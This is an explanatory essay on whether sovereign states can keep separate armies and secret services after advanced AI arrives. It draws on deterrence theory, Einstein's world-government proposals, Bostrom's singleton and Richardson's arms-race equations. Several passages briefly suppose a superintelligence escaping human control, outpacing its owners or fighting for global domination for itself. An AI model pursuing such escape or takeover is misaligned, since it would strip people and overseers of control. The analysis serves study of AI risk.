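# Can sovereign states keep separate armies and intelligence services once advanced AI exists?

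## States, armies, secret services and advanced AI

Most governments command an army, and many also run a secret service. They keep these forces because no higher authority can protect them from one another. Some writers argue that states cannot keep separate forces once artificial intelligence (AI) becomes far more capable than people. They expect the current arrangement to end in one state's victory over the rest, a ruinous war, the loss of human control over the AI, or a deliberate pooling of forces. The argument draws on political theory, nuclear strategy and forecasts about AI, and several of its terms have narrower meanings in those fields than in everyday speech.

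### Sovereignty and anarchy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command, which an armed gang lacks even when people obey it. The authority is supreme if nothing inside the borders outranks its holder, so it doesn't belong to the government of Pennsylvania, which the US constitution outranks. Because the authority is territorial, it covers the people who live inside the borders, whatever nation they feel they belong to. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere in how a sovereign governs, and the UN Charter prohibits attacks on a state's independence and territory.

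A state can hand over control of some matters and keep the rest. Many members of the European Union make trade and currency policy jointly with EU authorities but still govern their own defence. The worldwide system of states is fairly young. Scholars have traditionally dated its European beginnings to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but several historians and political scientists now dismiss that date as a myth. States came to cover all of the world's land only in the mid-20th century, as the European colonial empires broke up.

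In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber also described how monarchs gained this monopoly by taking the means of war, administration and finance from people who had held them independently. A world state, meaning a single authority with such a monopoly over the whole planet, would repeat this process by taking those means from states.

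No such authority exists, and students of international relations call its absence anarchy. EBSCO's reference article *Neorealism (international relations)* describes anarchy in this sense as leaving room for laws and procedures. States do trade, form alliances and sign treaties, but no one has the power to enforce the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Realism in International Relations* gives the standard ancient example. In 416 BC Athens offered the island of Melos a choice between surrender and destruction. The Melians appealed to justice and hoped that their Spartan allies would come. No court or police force could take up their appeal, and Athens destroyed Melos.

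Realists, who see international politics mainly as competition for power and security, conclude that each state must see to its own survival. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, held that without an outside authority a state cannot be sure that a friend will not become an enemy. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, he thought that the spread of democracy does not change this. Liberals give more weight to shared norms, trade and cooperation. They can also point out that Melos had posed no real threat to Athens, and that Athens lost the wider war a few years later. A realist will therefore expect any state that fears a rival's AI to arm against it, while a liberal can hope that states will recognise a common danger and act together.

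### What an army does

An army defends by physically stopping an attacker and conquers by physically taking what its government wants. Both require more strength than the opponent can bring against it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished such "brute force" from using armies to hurt people or threaten to hurt them. A government can bargain with its power to hurt, and Schelling called this bargaining coercion.

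Coercion includes deterrence, which uses threats to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw its troops. Both are unreliable because the target decides whether to comply. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, cites a review of five studies in which compellence succeeded only about 35 per cent of the time. A weaker state may refuse to give in because it cares more about the outcome. North Vietnam did so in the 1960s, and it eventually made victory require greater sacrifices than the United States would accept.

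A government can deter an attack by denial, which means convincing a possible attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh anything it could gain. During the Cold War the NATO allies had fewer ground troops than the Soviet bloc, so they relied on American nuclear weapons for both kinds of deterrence.

Schelling noticed that two armies cannot each overpower the other, but each may be able to hurt the other terribly, and an enemy's power to hurt does not by itself reduce one's own. A state that falls well behind in military strength can therefore still deter a stronger one, as long as its means of retaliation survive.

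That proviso became the central problem of nuclear strategy. In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, criticised the habit of comparing how many bombers and rockets each side had. He wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on "a capability to strike second". Strategists now use the term second-strike capability for the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

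Britain, for example, has four Vanguard-class submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet* states that at least one British nuclear-armed submarine has been on patrol, undetected, at all times since April 1969. If an enemy destroyed every British airfield, barracks and naval base in a single night, along with the submarines in port, the crew of the submarine at sea could still fire back. An enemy who knows this has little to gain from the attack.

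President Kennedy set out the conditions for deterrence in a 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) called one of the most authoritative statements of American policy. Enough forces must survive a first strike, get through the attacker's defences and inflict a loss that the attacker will not accept. A new technology could prevent any of these conditions from being met, for instance by locating submarines or shooting down their missiles.

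A state that arms for its own safety can, without intending to, make its neighbours less safe and lead them to arm in response, because they can see its tanks more easily than its intentions. Theorists call this the security dilemma.

### What a secret service does

The CIA, the main American foreign intelligence agency, collects and analyses foreign intelligence, carries out covert action on the president's orders and safeguards secrets, according to its *Our Mission* page. *The Role of Intelligence*, by a US commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, explains these tasks more fully.

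Collection means obtaining information about foreign people and events that a government cannot easily get from public sources or its diplomats. Agencies intercept communications, photograph sites from above and recruit human sources. Analysts then combine the results with public information.

Covert action means influencing political, military or economic conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. An agency might spread propaganda, support one faction in a foreign country or disrupt a terrorist group. Some witnesses told the commission that covert action had caused the United States more problems than it had solved, but the commission recommended keeping the option for cases with a compelling reason for secrecy.

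Counterintelligence is the work of guarding one's own secrets. It includes catching foreign spies, recruiting agents inside foreign services and checking that incoming information is genuine, since an opponent may be planting false information through double agents. The commission judged that agencies had historically done this badly, and that virtually all had suffered severe losses because they missed suspicious behaviour among their own employees.

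Secret services also help keep the peace. The commission called intelligence essential for monitoring treaties, and gave the dismantling of the former Soviet nuclear arsenal as an example. It also valued early warning, which gives leaders time to respond to a development abroad before it draws in their troops. The case for giving up secret services therefore differs from the case for giving up armies, because states without secret services would lose one way to check whether others had disarmed.

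### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people, though definitions differ on how capable those people must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

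An intelligence explosion would be very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems would build better successors, which would do the next round of research faster. Progress would also speed up because AI systems can be copied. Bengio notes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that training a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which could then run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. He reports that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years.

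MacAskill and Moorhouse give the argument a simple arithmetic. By their estimate, total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Write *s* for the share of all research work that AI does. The growth rate of the whole is then

*g* = *s* × *g*(AI) + (1 − *s*) × *g*(human).

While *s*, AI's share of the total, is close to zero, even very fast growth in AI's contribution hardly affects the total. Once *s* reaches a half, the total grows at least half as fast as AI's contribution. They conclude that a century of technological progress could then happen in a decade.

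To show what such a pace would mean for governments, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, with people still thinking and conferring at their usual speed. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

The arithmetic may be a poor guide to military power. More research effort does not produce proportionally more results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including the political scientist James Fearon, add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

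A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. Bengio thinks whoever controls the first superintelligence might gain enough power, through cyberattacks, political influence or military force, to stop others from building their own. He calls this a major threat to state sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues write that such a lead could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top. In Weber's terms, the winner would have a monopoly of force, though the losers might not regard it as legitimate. Fearon doubts the lead would be decisive because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to pass the leader's advances to its rivals before the leader could gain much from them.

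People disagree about how far off all this is. Rendall and colleagues report that AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems, and they say this is arguably an early stage of the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

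### Three versions of the claim

The statement that separate armies cannot last once advanced AI exists can mean any of three things:

- Advanced AI makes separate armies more dangerous.
- It makes them dangerous enough that states should give them up.
- Separate armies will disappear whatever states want.

Showing that advanced AI makes armies more dangerous requires comparing how likely war is, and how much harm it would do, with and without the AI. The history of arms races and crises is relevant, as are measurements of what AI systems can do.

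Whether states should give up their armies also depends on what would replace them. An authority with the only army on earth could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, as well as by the AI itself, among the dangers of the coming decades. How much risk of tyranny to accept to avoid a risk of war is partly a question of values, so historical evidence alone is not enough to answer it.

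The prediction that separate armies will disappear depends on a process that would run to completion even if states resisted it. Greater danger would not be enough, since nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous and the states that acquired them kept their armies. A strong case for giving armies up would not be enough either, because no authority above states can order them to do what would be best for all of them. Armies could also disappear without first becoming more dangerous, if a state with a decisive strategic advantage disarmed the others before they could fight.

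The answers may also change with the kind of AI. Current systems already affect the danger, though no state has used them to overpower all the others. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a potent tool for undermining cyber defences, and they fear that its military uses will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several powers might get AGI at nearly the same time, and this could speed up their rivalry while still leaving them roughly balanced. The prediction that separate armies will disappear depends most on superintelligence, because a lead large enough to overcome every rival at once is hardest to imagine without it. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so the evidence about what one could do to armies has to come from theory, weaker AI systems and the record of earlier weapons.

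## The argument that separate armies and secret services cannot last

The prediction that separate armies will disappear whatever states want needs a mechanism. The writers who first described one had the atomic bomb in mind. Later writers put AI in its place and added a danger that the bomb never posed, which is that the weapon might turn on its owner. None of them sets out the whole argument. Put together from their separate claims, it has five premises and a conclusion:

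1. Advanced AI can give the state that leads in it a decisive strategic advantage, or it can make mass destruction cheap.
2. Under anarchy, no state can be sure that a rival with such power will not use it.
3. Each state therefore arms, hides its work and hurries.
4. If states go on doing this for years, the result is conquest by one of them, a catastrophic war or loss of control over the AI.
5. Only pooling armed force and opening secret programmes removes the cause.

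Conclusion: states will either give up their separate armies and secret services or lose them.

The conclusion fails without premise 5. If a narrower treaty or better defences could also stop the race, states could choose one of those and keep their armies. There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, because the survivors of a catastrophic war might rebuild their separate armies, an objection Albert Einstein responded to.

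### Einstein and the atomic bomb

In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, which the New Zealand Herald reprinted in October 1945, Einstein argued that wars were inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power". He thought the bomb had changed only how destructive they would be, which made an old problem urgent, but he did not claim to know when the next war would come. Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, but Einstein kept making the same case. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* records him saying in January 1946 that preventing war was virtually impossible while sovereign states had "independent armaments".

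Einstein proposed a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which he called the only three powers with great military strength. They would commit all of that strength to it. The Soviet Union would present the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust over the secret of the bomb. Smaller countries could join or stay out. The government would control all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority. Einstein said he feared it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

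If states refused, he expected a world government to come anyway, in a more dangerous form, because war would leave one power dominating the rest. That would be his reason for thinking a catastrophic war would end separate armies. The war that had just finished is weak evidence that war leaves one dominant power, since by his own count it had left three great military powers.

In 1945 Einstein wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb until there was a world government to receive it, because he thought sharing it sooner would speed up the arms race. Two years later, in *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he was willing to start a partial world government without the Soviet Union, but only if it had no military secrets and let Soviet observers attend every session. He granted that a warlike state might exploit what it learned, but thought that countries which had pooled their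 strength would be strong enough to take the risk.

Einstein's discussion of military secrets is as close as any of these writers comes to addressing secret services, but he did not ask whether states should stop spying on each other. A union without secrets would leave foreign spies little to steal, but its members would still want to know what outsiders were building.

The 1947 essay also states most clearly what pooling would involve. Member states would hand over all their forces and keep only local police. Einstein wanted to mix soldiers from different states and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments, so that local loyalties would influence them less. No member could leave. He saw that this made civil war possible, and Austria-Hungary, his model for the army, broke apart in 1918. He still believed that world government was "certain to come in time"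 and that the question was how much would be lost in getting there. He thought a world government set up by the victor of another world war would depend on the victor's army and last only as long as the world stayed militarised.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, agreed in June 1946 that there could be no permanent peace without world government, according to Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*. Around 1960, two leading American realists, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, notes that neither could say how to create one when Washington and Moscow would never agree to it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at one point proposed waging war on the Soviet Union to create one. His proposal shows that the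 argument can itself be dangerous, because a leader who is convinced that war must come has a reason to start it while his side can still win.

### Herz and the territorial state

In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), the political scientist John Herz questioned whether the sovereign state could still protect its people, the job that had justified it. He called the state the "basic protective unit" and wrote that its meaning and function had become doubtful. A government that can stop armies at the border can protect the people behind it, but bombers and missiles fly over borders. Herz found the same worry in two eighteenth-century writers. Samuel Johnson had remarked that walls, mountains and seas would give no security against an army arriving through the clouds. Benjamin Franklin, after watching a balloon go up in Paris in 1783, doubted that any prince could afford enough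 troops to guard every place where such an army might land.

Herz also explained why two governments that both dread nuclear war might still not be safe from it. Even if each knows that war would be suicidal, neither can be certain that the other will act rationally, so each has to allow for an irrational attack. Each also knows that the other is making this allowance, and must allow for that in turn. Herz thought that this regress had no end and made sane calculation impossible, and that having more than two players would make matters worse. His reasoning supports premise 2, the claim that no state can be sure of its rivals, without assuming that any state wants to conquer another.

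Eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back some of his earlier ideas, though the journal's editors thought some readers might believe he had been right the first time. Events since 1957 had weakened his original thesis, because European colonies were becoming new territorial states with their own armies and every nuclear-armed state still had an army. A state can evidently survive long after it loses the ability to protect its people from attack. Anyone who argues that AI will make national armies useless therefore also has to show what would make them disappear.

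### From the bomb to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the AI version of this argument. He uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship and an AI that had overpowered everyone would all be singletons. The term therefore applies whether force is pooled deliberately or seized by one party.

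In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. His hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He imagined, for example, a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. He left open whether the hypothesis is true.

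The hypothesis supports the part of premise 1 about cheap mass destruction, but it fits poorly with the remedy. If the danger comes from a handful of people with a new biological weapon, merging the Chinese and American armies would do little to reduce it. Governments would need to police their own populations more closely, and might need their intelligence services more than before.

Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI. Offensive realists hold that under anarchy, states are safest when they gain power at others' expense. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello among the writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Herz is sometimes called a forerunner of offensive realism, but Stirk (2005) calls this a misreading in *John H. Herz*, because Herz thought that states wanted security. States that want only security might stop racing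 once each could see that the others had stopped, but states that want dominance would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The security-seeking states might not need to merge their armies to stop racing.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe how an arms race between states could become a race between machines. They quote a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. A character in it reasons that once both superpowers have reached the limit with nuclear weapons, they can only improve the commander's brain. In his account, each side builds a strategic computer, and because a computer that sees ten moves ahead beats one that sees nine, each side must keep enlarging its own. A parliament that stops to debate the computer's requests gives the enemy time to pull ahead, so parliaments lose their say and people become pawns of the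 two machines.

Turchin and Denkenberger think something like this could happen without any government intending it. Armies already use AI in drones and will extend it to planning, logistics and targeting. A military project whose AI cooperates with its owners would have an edge over one whose AI has to escape from them first. A state that was falling behind might use force, perhaps even nuclear weapons, against the leader's computing facilities, chip factories or scientists before it was too late. The risk of attack would give even private projects a reason to work in secret. Foreseeing the danger may not prevent it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that scientists in the 1940s predicted where the nuclear arms race could lead, and it went ahead anyway.

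Turchin and Denkenberger are less sure that one side would win. If a thousand teams succeeded at random times within the same year, the first two successes would come about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that few teams are aiming at general AI, so the real gap could be much longer. The outcome depends on whether the gap widens or narrows. Bostrom expects it to widen because improvement gets easier as the AI gets better. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress may follow a logarithmic curve, which flattens out and lets the team behind catch up. In that case, no team would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Turchin and Denkenberger expect several AIs to settle into two camps and a cold war, which they call only "semi-stable" because each side would keep hoping to win.

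Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, describes how the number of powers could fall without war in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Large organisations waste effort because their members want different things and hide information from one another. Dai argues that copies of one AGI would share the same values and could simply ask each other for the truth, so an organisation run by them could keep growing long after bureaucracy would have stopped a human one. At the extreme, one AGI running a whole economy would be the most efficient arrangement, and countries that rejected it would fall behind in wealth and bargaining power. Bostrom had made a related point about secrecy in *Superintelligence*, that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

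The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the argument about companies applies to countries. A firm that is less efficient than its competitors goes bankrupt, but a country that is less efficient than its neighbours usually survives. Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards centralising. Dai replied that countries also compete for power and prestige. He acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and that this was a warning about theories like his. Even if he is right, efficiency would first produce a very centralised China and a very centralised United States, and something else would have to merge the two.

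Elias Carayannis and John Draper come closer to a remedy. They argue that a superintelligence that emerges while war is still a normal tool of policy could fight for global domination, either for a state or for itself. They propose a universal peace treaty to end existing wars and prevent new ones. The treaty would leave its signatories' armies in place, and there is no authority above states to enforce it. It would work only if changing what states regard as acceptable were enough, which Einstein did not believe.

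### How a small yearly risk adds up

Premise 4, that a continuing race ends in disaster, depends on the fact that a small yearly risk can add up to a large one over many years. Rendall and colleagues use the same reasoning when they write of the "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run.

Let *p*₁ be the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if the first passes safely, and so on. The chance of at least one catastrophe within *n* years is

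*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose the risk is 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.37, so

*P* = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the probability that one will have happened reaches one half after 69 years. The 1 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real risk. A lower constant risk only delays the catastrophe. At 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative probability is about 10 per cent after one century and 63 per cent after ten centuries.

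The total behaves very differently if the yearly risk changes, as these examples show:

| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% every year | 10% | 100% |
| 1% at first, then 2% lower each year than the year before | 35% | 39% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 14% | 14% |
| 1% at first, then 2% higher each year than the year before | 96% | 100% |

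If the yearly risk of catastrophe halves every decade, the yearly chances add up to only about 15 percentage points over an unlimited future, so catastrophe remains unlikely. With a slower decline, catastrophe can be certain eventually but too distant to matter in practice. For example, if the chance in year *t* were 1 per cent divided by *t*, the probability that a catastrophe had occurred would take more than 10²⁹ years to reach one half.

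The dispute is therefore over how the risk changes over time. Einstein's claim that war is "inevitable" holds only if the risk does not fall towards zero too quickly, and anarchy alone does not guarantee that. Governments can reduce the risk by learning from a crisis, installing hotlines and putting their missiles where a first strike cannot reach them. They can also raise it by automating their forces or letting more countries acquire the means of mass destruction. Craig is pessimistic and quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that deterrence would have to last "roughly between now and the death of the sun". But even over that long a period, war is inevitable only if the risk never becomes negligible.

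With AI, the annual risk may not be constant. It could be concentrated in the few years when one state is close to superintelligence and the others fear being left behind. Five such years at 10 per cent each would give a total risk of 41 per cent, even if every later year were perfectly safe. Making this case does not require assuming a long future, only evidence that those particular years would be so dangerous.

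### Eighty years without nuclear war

The best counterexample is the nuclear age. The first three premises describe the late 1940s quite well if the atomic bomb takes the place of AI. The bomb made mass destruction far cheaper. For four years only the United States had it, and the Soviet Union could not be sure how the Americans would use it. Both sides then raced to arm and hid their work. Yet after some eighty years, no state has conquered the rest, no two states have fought a nuclear war, and most states still keep separate armies.

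Defenders of the argument can reply that the world has been lucky. Craig points out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to nuclear war over an issue that did not affect either superpower's basic security. In a future crisis, a warning system might fail or a leader might panic. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for eighty years would still have been 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year the chance would have been 92 per cent, so the record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, at which the chance would have been less than 2 per cent.

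Luck is not a complete reply, though, because each year without nuclear war is also some evidence that the danger is low. Someone in 1945 might have thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero, for an average of 1 per cent. After eighty years without nuclear war, that person should give the higher figure a probability of only about one in six, which lowers the estimated risk for the next year to about 0.3 per cent. A near miss such as the Cuban missile crisis raises the estimate again, by an amount that depends on how close it came to war.

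Another reply is that nuclear weapons have features that AI lacks. A state whose submarines could retaliate after a nuclear attack can still deter a rival with slightly more warheads. AI capabilities are also harder to assess than planes and missiles, which are fairly easy to count. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could look at the same AI systems, disagree about who was ahead, and go to war each expecting to win. Unlike a warhead, an AI system might also improve itself or pursue goals of its own.

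The two replies conflict. If nuclear peace was mostly luck, Einstein was right about the bomb, and separate armies were already too dangerous before AI. If special features kept the peace, he was wrong about the bomb, and anyone arguing that AI makes separate armies too dangerous must show that those features would be absent or that AI would remove them. The second position is easier to defend because it does not require eighty years of good luck, but it leaves more to prove. If a superintelligence could not find submarines or stop missiles, the most important of those features would remain.

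### What later evidence has to settle

The premises need different kinds of evidence, and the writers who hold one often reject another.

| Premise | Who supports it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A lead can be decisive, or mass destruction cheap | Bostrom on both; Turchin and Denkenberger on a decisive lead if AI progress is very fast | Whether leads in AI widen or narrow, and whether nuclear forces would survive |
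| 2. No state can be sure of its rivals | Herz; Tinnirello | Whether states can check what others are doing with AI |
| 3. States arm, hide and hurry | Turchin and Denkenberger | What the United States and China have actually done |
| 4. The race ends in conquest, catastrophe or loss of control | Einstein, on conquest and war; Lem's character, on loss of control | The record of past arms races, and how well people can control advanced AI |
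| 5. Only pooling and openness remove the cause | Einstein | Whether arms control or other limits could work with armies still separate |

Premise 2 is the most secure, because it requires only uncertainty about other governments, and that is easy to find. Premise 3 is more doubtful than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of a race very seriously, but they think it is unclear whether China is racing at all, and say secrecy has not reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

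Premise 5 has the least support. The writers on AI mostly look for remedies short of merging armies. Turchin and Denkenberger list a ban on AI, an internationally controlled AI that would block dangerous rivals, and many AIs that keep one another in check. Rendall and colleagues put most hope in joint research on AI safety. Although any of these remedies could fail, the argument holds only if all of them do.

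The argument also requires pooling to work, and a world government would have risks of its own. If it had a constant 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, the chance over a century would again be 63 per cent. The philosopher Immanuel Kant opposed a world state because, if it became a tyranny, its subjects would have no foreign country to flee to and no outside power to help them. Craig, following the political scientist Daniel Deudney, answers that rulers have usually justified repression by pointing to enemies abroad, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

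## How arms races start and when they end in war

Two premises of the argument are that states under anarchy hurry to arm themselves, and that years of this end in disaster. Many people drew the same lesson from the First World War. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the war, tried to express the idea in equations.

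### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the arms of country A and *y* the arms of country B. They could be budgets, warships or anything else a rival might fear. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's arms are growing. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, so a government that scares easily has a high *k*. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the growth because the more arms A has, the more they cost to keep up. The last term, *g*, is grievance, meaning reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as an old territorial claim. Goodwill makes *g* negative. The second equation describes B in the same way.

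Arms levels stop changing when both speeds are zero, which happens at

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

The two countries settle there if *ab* > *kl*, which is equivalent to (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) < 1. The ratio *k*/*a* is how much A eventually adds for each unit that B adds, and *l*/*b* is the same for B. If the product is below one, each round of reaction is smaller than the one before and the race dies down, but if it is above one, each round is bigger.

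Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10, with time in years. If *k* = *l* = 0.9, both countries settle at (10 + 9)/(1 − 0.81) = 100. If *k* = *l* = 1.1, the formula gives −100, which no army can have, and spending runs away. Starting with no arms, each side would have roughly:

| After | *k* = *l* = 0.9 | *k* = *l* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 11 |
| 10 years | 63 | 172 |
| 20 years | 86 | 639 |
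| 50 years | 99 | 14,741 |

After a year the two races look almost the same, so a government could not easily tell which kind it was in.

Grievance affects the level of arms but not whether the race is stable. Doubling *g* and *h* in the stable case makes both sides settle at 200 instead of 100. In the unstable case, goodwill can lead to disarmament if both sides start with few enough arms. With *k* = *l* = 1.1 and *g* = *h* = −10, two countries that each start below 100 disarm completely, while two that each start above 100 race without limit.

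### What AI might change, and what the equations omit

If AI made every part of an arms race ten times as fast, including the restraints on it, the race would reach the same end sooner. AI would change the outcome if it sped up governments' reactions but not the restraint imposed by budgets and parliaments. Cheaper weapons would weaken that restraint directly. If automation cut the restraint terms *a* and *b* from 1 to 0.8, a stable race with *k* = *l* = 0.9 would become a runaway one. On grievance, Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could enable deception and propaganda on a broad scale, including by third parties.

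Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair is stable. If each country has a brake of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, any two would settle, but all three together would not, because each would react to its two rivals at a combined rate of 1.2, which is greater than its brake.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The governments in them know each other's arms exactly and cannot decide to stop, offer a deal or attack. Even a runaway race need not lead to war. A critic told Richardson that infinite spending looked more like bankruptcy than war, and Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt that way.

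Richardson's equations have not fitted the data well either. He saw support for them in the exponential growth of both European alliances' military spending between 1908 and 1914. But Smith points out that an arms lobby inside each country, or a third enemy common to both, could produce the same growth. Most surveys of the research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson's model can help identify what would make an arms race escalate without limit, but it is much less useful for forecasting one.

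The model may suit AI particularly badly. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that it breaks down for technologies with increasing returns, where each additional unit of effort yields more than the last. AI could be such a technology if, as Bostrom expects, each improvement makes the next one easier. Weaker rivals would then have reason to turn to different weapons. A race might also be able to settle at several different levels of armament, so an agreement could move both sides from a high level to a low one.

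### Jervis's security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) offers an explanation of why Richardson's *k* and *l* might be high in one period and low in another. It begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who thinks someone else may run after a rabbit has a reason to do so first. States that would all prefer mutual disarmament can fail to reach it for the same reason. Unlike the hunters, states also face the security dilemma, in which the means one state uses to protect itself can also threaten others. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid anyone's coast or cut off anyone's trade.

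Officials sometimes overlook the cooperative option. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It set out the consequences if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building. Jervis observed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

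He argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The offence-defence balance involves two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If ninety cents is enough, each response is smaller than the spending that prompted it and the race can settle, much as it does in Richardson's stable case. The second is whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike or to wait. This matters most in a crisis, when a government that expects an attack may try to strike first.

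Combining the two variables gives four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm like aggressors, and crises reward striking first | A security dilemma remains, but peaceful states may all be fairly safe |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

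Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but the same armies can do both. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, mainly because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. He argued that if they had understood their own technology, they would have been in the bottom right, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first.

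His nuclear example of the safest case was a world in which both superpowers relied on missiles carried by submarines that the other side could not find. Such missiles are of little use for hunting submarines, so one side could build more of them without the other needing to respond. In Richardson's terms, this brings *k* close to zero.

### Where AI fits

AI mostly belongs in the top row. A system that finds software flaws helps one user to repair them and another to break in. A data centre can run both drug research and weapons research, and outsiders can't see which it is running. Counting data centres would not show how good the systems inside them were. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Some military products may be easier to classify, but their software could often be copied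 or adapted for other uses.

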